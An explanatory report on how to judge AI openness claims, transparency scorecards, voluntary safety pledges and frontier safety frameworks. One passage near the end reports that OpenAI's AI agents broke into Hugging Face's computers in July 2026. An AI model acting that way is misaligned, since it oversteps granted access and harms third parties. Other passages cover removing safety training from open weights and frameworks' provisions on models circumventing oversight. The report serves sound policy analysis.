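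Copyright law provides another argument against requiring developers to publish their training data. As All Things Open points out, the European Union has copyright exceptions that allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. A publication rule would push open developers towards breaking the law or using much smaller datasets, while closed competitors carried on as before. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the software industry analyst firm RedMonk regards both sides' concerns as legitimate and doubts that any single definition could satisfy both.

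The OSI's case is more convincing for modifying models than for studying them. Most people who adapt a model start from its weights and add their own data. But checking whether a model did well on an exam because the questions were in its training data requires searching that data, and the OSI accepts that the data is important for study.

The data description is also hard to verify. To prove that it is detailed enough to build an equivalent system, someone would have to build one. Few outsiders could afford to do that for a leading model, so most have to take the developer's word that the description is sufficient.

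Governments have since adopted a stricter position. In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, agreed on a non-binding vocabulary for AI openness. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft it, the vocabulary excuses developers from releasing data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. A developer that withheld shareable data to keep it from competitors would clearly fail that test, but could more easily argue that it met the OSI's own definition as written.

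### Scales of openness

All four tiers of the G7 vocabulary require the developer to release the model's weights and the code to run it, free of charge.

| Tier | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | All of it, unless sharing is impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
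| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

The G7 also asks anyone who calls an AI "open" to say which components are available. This may be its most useful recommendation, because a reader can check a list of components without taking a side on what "open" means.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open source software projects, has a more detailed scheme called the Model Openness Framework. It covers 17 components and has three classes, each of which includes the requirements of the class below:

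- Class III, Open Model, requires the final weights and the architecture, with documents such as a technical report, test results and a description of the data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training data, a research paper and weights saved partway through training.

The framework requires open licences throughout, so a model under a restrictive licence doesn't qualify even for Class III. The framework is a good checklist, but the class alone can mislead, because a developer that released all its data but not its testing code would stay in Class III with developers that released no data.

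The European Open Source AI Index, run by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, scores models instead of sorting them into classes. It uses 15 features in three groups: availability (such as weights, data and training code), documentation (such as papers and model cards) and access (such as licences and ways of running the model). Dingemanse and Liesenfeld compare openness to press freedom, which also has several parts that can vary separately.

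The index's August 2026 list has 123 entries and appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, is first, and the Swiss public model Apertus is second. Ai2's OLMo 3 is fourth, gpt-oss 61st, DeepSeek V3.2 74th, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 82nd and Llama 4 86th. Small differences in rank mean little, because long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests tied scores.

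The list shows that a company's reputation is a poor guide to how open a particular model is. Meta's speech-recognition system Omnilingual ASR is 16th, while its Llama 3 is 117th. The list also doesn't always match the OSI's results. LLM360's CrystalCoder passed the OSI's trial, but an LLM360 model listed as Crystal is 111th.

### Three open models, feature by feature

OLMo 3, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 all date from the second half of 2025, and people call all three open. The table compares them on ten features under the index's three headings. The marks are based on what each developer published and are not the index's own scores.

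| Feature | OLMo 3 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | | | |
| Weights of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of the base model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weights saved during training | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Training code | Yes | No | Partly |
| **Documentation** | | | |
| Technical account of the training | Yes | Partly | Yes |
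| Description of the data | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Model card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Access** | | | |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open source licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three do equally well on access, which most users notice first. They differ in the materials available for finding out how each model was made. If OLMo 3 gives a strange answer about a historical event, a researcher can search its training data for the source and test versions saved during training to see when the error appeared. With gpt-oss, the researcher can only ask the model more questions and guess at the cause.

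A base model is a model before its developer trains it to follow instructions, and comparing it with the finished model shows what that later training changed. The index lists gpt-oss's base model as "unspecified". DeepSeek's mark for training code is "partly" because RedMonk credits the company with releasing some code, though not the full pipeline.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions a usage policy on top of the Apache licence. The policy requires little more than obeying the law, so it hardly counts as a restriction. DeepSeek V3.2 has a plain MIT licence, without the kind of use policy that Toscano found in DeepSeek's other licensing.

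If "partly" counts as half, OLMo 3 scores ten, DeepSeek V3.2 seven and gpt-oss five. The European index ranks gpt-oss above DeepSeek V3.2, so a different choice of features can reverse the order of two fairly close models. OLMo 3 is clearly the most open of the three by both methods. On the G7 scale, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.2 are both Open Weights AI, and OLMo 3 belongs at or very near the top.

### What surveys of released models found

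In 2026, RedMonk sorted 68 models by the G7's tiers. It found 28 closed models, 20 with weights under approved open source licences, 20 with weights under other licences, and none that qualified as open source AI. That August, Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition of open source AI requires.

Fully open models exist, but neither survey found one among the leading models. RedMonk named OLMo and Pythia as models that provide data, code and weights, but left them out because they weren't competitive with the rest of its sample. Including them would have changed its result from none of 68 to two of 70. Mozilla opens its report by praising a Swiss public model, evidently Apertus, whose makers released everything.

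One reason is money. The Open Source Initiative cites figures from an earlier edition of Mozilla's report, in which open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. Publishing the data would also help competitors and could give evidence to copyright owners considering a lawsuit. Ai2 and the Apertus team can accept these drawbacks more easily because they have no shareholders.

RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the usual term for what most developers release, leaving "open source" to describe source code. It would welcome that change, and its view is reasonable. A strict definition of "open source" protects the term's meaning even if few models meet it.

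### OpenAI's releases since GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only the smallest version, which had about 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it worried that people would use the model to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, it released the full weights, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

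This staged release gave outsiders time to study each version before the next one. The method was sensible because OpenAI could still decide to stop at each stage, even though Altman has since called the worry misplaced.

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI switched to selling access through an API, and it kept the weights of its later flagship models private. It still released the weights of some other models, including Whisper, a 2022 speech-recognition model that ranks 20th in the European index, well above gpt-oss.

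The success of DeepSeek's open models changed OpenAI's mind about releasing open language models. In January 2025, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in how it opened its models to developers (Fortune, 2025). Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, then promised "a very capable open language model in the coming months" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lightcap said customers wanted to adapt models to special tasks and run them where they had full control of their data.

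This was a decent promise by the six questions, because it named an act that anyone could verify and a rough deadline. OpenAI postponed the launch in July, and The Decoder (2025) reported then that Altman could give no new date. It released two gpt-oss models on August 5, about four months after Lightcap's statement. These were open-weight models, although OpenAI had promised an open model. Fortune notes that the training data and methods behind OpenAI's most advanced models stayed secret.

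### Meta's return to open weights

Meta was for years the best-known American advocate of open models. It gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in early 2023 and allowed most commercial use from Llama 2 onwards. Meta called the models open source, although Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

Meta changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first model in a new family. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as proprietary and a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg said at the time that the family would also include new open source models.

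Four months later, Meta returned to open weights. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, on August 10, 2026. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) calls its Apache 2.0 licence "permissive", and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, prefers it to "the janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the model as "open source!", but an approved licence alone doesn't make a model open source.

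Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release more open-weight models soon. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. This model is far larger than Glimmer, and the commercial terms of Meta's own licence let "many developers" use it for free. This implies that others must pay or ask permission, so the model is probably only Weights Available AI on the G7 scale.

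Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not release its most advanced technology. Meta's terms get stricter as its models get better. Glimmer is free for any use, Muse Spark Open has conditions, and Muse Wonder cannot be downloaded.

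Kitson also connects Muse Spark Open to Europe's AI Act, which exempts open source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer looks like a better candidate for the exemption, because Muse Spark Open's licence has commercial conditions and a model of its size may well count as a systemic risk. But the exemption gives developers a legal reason, as well as a marketing one, to want the open source label.

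### The case for releasing weights

Researchers with a copy of a model's weights can keep testing the same version for years, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse them access or replace the model halfway through a study. Meta argues that open releases help safety work advance across the field. But the OSI says that people who have only the weights may be unable to fully audit or secure a system, and the comparison with OLMo 3 supports this.

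The evidence on competition is stronger. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one benchmark index and cost 60% as much. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching models easy. Seven of the eight open models came from China, which helps explain why Zuckerberg wants the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

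Users who have a model's weights are also more independent, because the developer cannot raise the price or shut the model down. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. These communities gained control by restricting the data, so independence doesn't always come from openness.

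In his broadest argument, Zuckerberg wrote in August that everyone else will be worse off if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg has also suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. If so, keeping Muse Wonder secret could be dangerous too.

### The case against, and the replies

Aidan Clark, who led the work on OpenAI's open model, explained its postponement in July 2025 by writing, "This one can't be deprecated." A developer that later finds a dangerous flaw can publish a warning and a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

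Safeguards are the other problem, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and reports strong results, but it matters more what the model can do after a hostile user removes that training. OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss before release by training the larger model to be as capable as its researchers could make it at biological and cyber tasks. The model still fell short of the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls High. This is good evidence for releasing that model in August 2025, but it is little evidence about the stronger models that have followed.

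As defenders of release point out, one more model often adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable. This makes the lag between open and closed models important. By Mozilla's figures, the lag is about four months. If that holds for dangerous abilities too, and developers keep releasing what they build, an ability that first appears in a closed model will be available without enforceable safeguards about four months later. Closed developers can use those months to help others prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. But the defenders' argument doesn't apply to the first developer to release a model more dangerous than those people can already download.

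Even when a model's weights are private, competitors can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using this technique, called distillation. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

The companies' positions on open weights mostly match their businesses. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 25 signatories defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. Nvidia, which led the effort, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which earn money from access to closed models, didn't sign, although OpenAI and Google have both released open weights. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights that summer and decided against it.

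Meta's practice of offering a model as a closed product first and releasing its weights later is a reasonable compromise. As with the staged release of GPT-2, the company can watch for misuse before it takes a step it cannot undo. But it learns only how people behave while the safeguards are in place. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said that the model had met the thresholds in its safety framework and that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The full report should be published before an irreversible release.

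## Score what developers disclose and which pledges they keep

Meta's promised evaluation report for Muse Spark Open is harder to check than its release of the weights, because readers must know what such a report should contain to notice what is missing. Several research groups check for such gaps across many companies and publish scores. These scores rest mostly on companies' public statements, so a company may score low because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did.

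### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The most detailed scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers from Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition and apparently the latest, published in December 2025. It assesses 13 companies, each on one flagship model, with 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators.

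| Domain | Indicators | Subjects | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, cost | 9.2 (27%) |
| Model | 30 | Design, abilities, risks, release | 13.8 (46%) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage, rules for users, monitoring after release | 17.8 (49%) |

The researchers contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked each for a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed. For another six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports themselves from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. They did not score the remaining ten, which included Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

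Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its provisional score and could correct the record or dispute the score, which raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points at this stage, more than xAI's final score.

The procedure rewards companies that cooperate. Those that wrote their own reports average 54 points, compared with 25 for those that didn't. A company can disclose facts in its report that no outsider could have found, such as how it organises its staff. But secretive companies are also less likely to write a report, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the method.

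### Scoring one indicator

To earn the point for Indicator 16, a company must state the size of its training data in a suitable unit, such as tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), to at least one significant figure and separately for each type of data, such as text or images. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM states that it trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens, and it scores 1. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the size for OpenAI's o3 as "Not disclosed", and OpenAI scores 0.

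A company's total is the sum of 100 such decisions, and some points are easier to earn than others. IBM earned three points by stating that it had acquired no new human-written training data, and two more by stating that it doesn't train on its customers' prompts. These points are fair, because a clear "none" is useful information, but OpenAI could not earn them this way, because it uses data from its users and from human trainers. The scorers were also a little generous to IBM. They assessed it on Granite 3.3, but its answer about the computing power used in training describes Granite 3.0.

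### What companies disclosed in 2025

The average score was 40.69, and the median was OpenAI's 35. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The next seven companies ranged from Anthropic at 46 to Alibaba at 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Companies disclose least about how they build their models. OpenAI earned one of the 34 upstream points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. The average company earned 15% of the points on the properties of training data, such as its size and languages. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost to build, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively.

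Disclosure is also poor on what happens after release. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

Test results are easier to find but hard to interpret. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but none reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a model may have scored well partly because the answers were in that data. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities than risks because good ability results help sell a model, while bad risk results could be used in a lawsuit.

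Google defends withholding some information by arguing that figures on computing power, combined with other details, would help competitors and bad actors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues reply, in effect, that IBM earned every upstream point, so secrecy is a choice. IBM's example doesn't fully prove this, because its Granite model, with 8 billion parameters, doesn't compete with the most advanced systems, and the methods behind it are presumably worth less to a rival. But Google also didn't disclose who tested a model for risks, and its argument doesn't justify that omission.

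### Averages that describe nobody

Five of the 13 companies released the weights of their flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. The average for the five together is:

(95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) ÷ 5 = 50

Open developers average 50, though none of them scored within 15 points of that. The eight companies with closed models average 35. Without IBM, the open developers' lead shrinks from 15 points to four, so releasing weights evidently doesn't make a company forthcoming about anything else.

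Comparisons between years are even less reliable. The average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, with OpenAI dropping from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were altered, merged or split versions of old ones. The researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

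The set of companies assessed also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored about 22 on average. For the nine companies in both editions, the published changes average out to a fall of only five or six points. Much of that fall comes from Mistral, which the researchers assessed on an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

A better way to find backsliding is to compare a company's answers to the same question in different years. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. Meta once gave the number of chips it trained on, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. These details are minor, but both companies had been willing to disclose them a year earlier.

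A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, either. A company earns the point for risk tests by publishing precise results. One that reported its model helped with 80% of requests for bomb-making instructions would earn the same point as one that reported 1%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave when they act as autonomous agents, on which open-weight models did worst. That is compatible with open developers' higher average for disclosure, because publishing test results lets other people see a danger but doesn't fix it.

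### Checking a system card

A system card is the main place where a developer reports risks. An outsider can check its timing by comparing its date with the date the public could first use the model, and its content by comparing it with the developer's own list of dangerous abilities and with the card for the developer's previous model. A good card gives results for each ability, names the outside testers, and says which version of the model they tested.

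OpenAI's card for o3, from April 2025, does fairly well. OpenAI published it on launch day, with results for each of the three categories of danger in its safety framework. The card lists outside testers, including the nonprofit METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States. According to the card, the outside testers received both early versions and the final release candidate. Its weakness is that nobody else can repeat all of the risk tests, because OpenAI's published test code leaves some out.

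Google did worse on timing with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened the model to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google justified the delay by calling the first release experimental. That is a weak excuse, because people were already using the model, and accepting it would let developers put off reporting by labeling a release experimental.

Meta disclosed too little about Llama 4, which it released that April. The model card estimated the carbon emissions from training, which no other big American technology company disclosed. But Wan and colleagues note that Meta published no technical report. The report for Llama 2 had described the kinds of harmful answers Meta was trying to prevent, and Meta disclosed nothing similar for Llama 4.

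Muse Spark Open raised the timing problem again in October 2026. Meta's delay is worse than Google's in one respect, because Google could have switched Gemini off if its late model card had revealed a serious danger.

### The White House commitments

Developers have also made promises to governments. In 2023, 15 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

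The first version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model released by then. Read literally, it let a company release a slightly weaker model without any obligations. A revised version for the second group of signatories covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They gave a company a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two of them scored each company on each indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, well below the FMTI's rate. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. For example, it is unclear what "protecting children" requires of a company that makes language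 models.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its other figures for the 16 companies fit only 17%.)

A zero doesn't show that a company broke its word, because the companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. They also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security without revealing much that would help a thief. The FMTI later found that eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, some for the first time because its researchers had asked.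 Much of the earlier silence was therefore unnecessary, and these new disclosures are the best evidence that scorecards can change what companies do.

High scores should be read as carefully as zeros. The commitment on marking AI-generated content averages 92%, largely because companies that make no sound or images earned the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

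OpenAI's 83% therefore means that it published adequate evidence on 25 points. It doesn't mean that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises, or that the promises changed what it did. The points it missed include reporting its model's limitations and having a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it. That requirement would have been easy to include in 2023 and would have put the burden of proof on the companies.

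### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, were better written. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders can check whether it did so on time. The framework had to define an intolerable level of risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

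The record on publishing is decent but incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies with published frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), at least two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI), had still not published a full framework by June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

The pledge to pause has fared worse. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before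 governments have put anything durable in its place. That seems right for the pledge to pause, which is the most demanding promise in the companies' frameworks, even though more companies have frameworks than in 2024.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

A promise that includes a number should be easy to check. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for this work over the next four years.

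OpenAI never said how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much the team received, or which work counted towards the total. Without that information, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was on course to keep its pledge. The pledge was also smaller than many people assumed, because it covered only a share of the computing power secured by that date. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then, the pledge would cover 20,000 of them, or 2% of the total if the company later had a million.

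The only evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promise came from insiders. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share of compute.

This is fairly strong evidence about the team, but it doesn't quite settle whether OpenAI kept its pledge. OpenAI could argue that other groups carried on the research and that the four years last until July 2027. It would need to produce figures to support that argument, and it has shown no sign of doing so. One of the FMTI's indicators covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams building its model, and the sample answer allots 15% to safety. OpenAI disclosed nothing for this indicator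 in 2025, while DeepSeek, IBM and Writer all earned the point. If OpenAI had published safety's share of its computing power each year, outsiders could have checked whether it was keeping its pledge.

### Why the rankings disagree

The AI Safety Index works differently from the other two scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to June 3, 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

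| Company | FMTI, 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 53% | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 77% | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Did not sign | F |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | Did not sign | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | Did not sign | F |
| xAI | 14 | Did not sign | F |

All three put Anthropic near the top of the leading developers, and the two that cover xAI put it at or near the bottom. Their results differ most for OpenAI, IBM and DeepSeek.

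OpenAI came first on the White House commitments because it has many of the safety programmes they reward, such as testing by outsiders and agreements to share information with the government. A third of the FMTI's points are for explaining how a company built its model, which OpenAI hardly does. IBM, by contrast, documents its training thoroughly but had published less about safety programmes by the end of 2024.

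DeepSeek's position depends on the same questions. It scored three points below OpenAI on the FMTI, but without the upstream domain, OpenAI would have 34 of the remaining 66 points and DeepSeek at most 25. DeepSeek discloses a fair amount about its design and hardware but has not published a safety framework, and the institute's reviewers failed it on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A programmer who wants to know how a model works may reasonably prefer the FMTI's ranking, but the institute's is more relevant to someone worried about misuse.

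Experts who use their judgement can mark down a safety framework that exists but contains little, which would earn the point on a yes-or-no question. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check the result or see whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's score. Some of the reviewers also campaign for tighter control of AI, including Sneha Revanur, who runs an advocacy group. Their grades may still be right, but a company could fairly object that it wasn't judged neutrally.

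The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

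## Check safety frameworks against what the company did

A grade like OpenAI's C can reflect how well a safety framework is written, but it can't show whether the company followed the framework when doing so meant giving something up. Two events in 2026 gave outsiders good chances to check. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI rated its next model, Astra, at the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework, and then released it.

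### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer names a threat, decides how capable a model would have to be to make that threat much worse, tests for that level, and states which safeguards the model would need if it got there. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three threats: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

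Each threat has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model could run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those should be, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has.

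OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a warning score for each one in advance. If a model reaches that score, OpenAI may order slower studies by experts. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. This is sensible, but it requires OpenAI to run the model in its most dangerous form.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership then accepts or rejects them. The OpenAI Foundation's SSC oversees these decisions and can halt a release.

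The framework's main exception lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor did and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair reading, but the conditions matter because the duty to announce the change lets outsiders notice it. Fortune also pointed out that the previous version of the framework had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

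An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for covering models that might misbehave inside the company. But it criticized the framework for stating no level of assurance for its safeguards, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is right about High models, whose safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk by OpenAI's own estimate, but the rule to halt at Critical is much firmer.

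### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and a European Union code of practice. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two frameworks overlap, but several important clauses differ.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
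|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, from one incident |
| Stopping development | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No explicit halt |
| Stopping release | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
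| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it decides a model needs deeper tests and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal use | Covers significant agents that only OpenAI uses, and Critical models in development | Covers released models, and internal ones "in some cases" |
| If a competitor is less careful | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions | No such clause |
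| Revision | Review at least once a year | Assessment at least every 12 months, with material changes published within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. The coalition is right about the provisions for stopping development. The new framework's top tier for cyber ability repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt. The framework instead says that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI should not continue if the risk is unacceptable, but an implied limit is easier to dispute than an explicit instruction to halt.

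The difference on outside testing is smaller than it looks, because the older promise depends on OpenAI deciding that a model needs deeper tests. OpenAI could therefore skip outside testers under either document. For internal use, the new framework covers the risk that models circumvent oversight only "in some cases", which OpenAI doesn't list.

The new framework is stricter in other ways. It covers much smaller disasters, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

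Enforcement matters more than any of these clauses. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework. The older framework, which contains the promise to halt, is a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite and no regulator can directly enforce.

### Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company originally promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It removed that unconditional promise in a February 2026 revision. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it would consider a delay mainly if it were leading the field and the danger were serious. The argument for this change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones determine how fast the technology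 develops.

That argument is reasonable, but the new condition is hard for outsiders to check. They would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was, and Anthropic would judge that itself. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival has the same weakness.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress. The company can meet it by observing a speed-up or by expecting one. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that progress on some tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

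Declaring a threshold based on a forecast is good practice because it leaves time to prepare. A securities filing is also a better place to do so than a blog, because the law punishes companies for misleading investors. But the announcement has less force than it would have had in 2023, because crossing a threshold now leads mostly to more safeguards and reporting, not to an unconditional pause.

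Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, works in much the same way. It sets "Critical Capability Levels" for each threat and uses tests that should give a warning before a model reaches those levels. A September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the threats it covers, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

### The first signs in May

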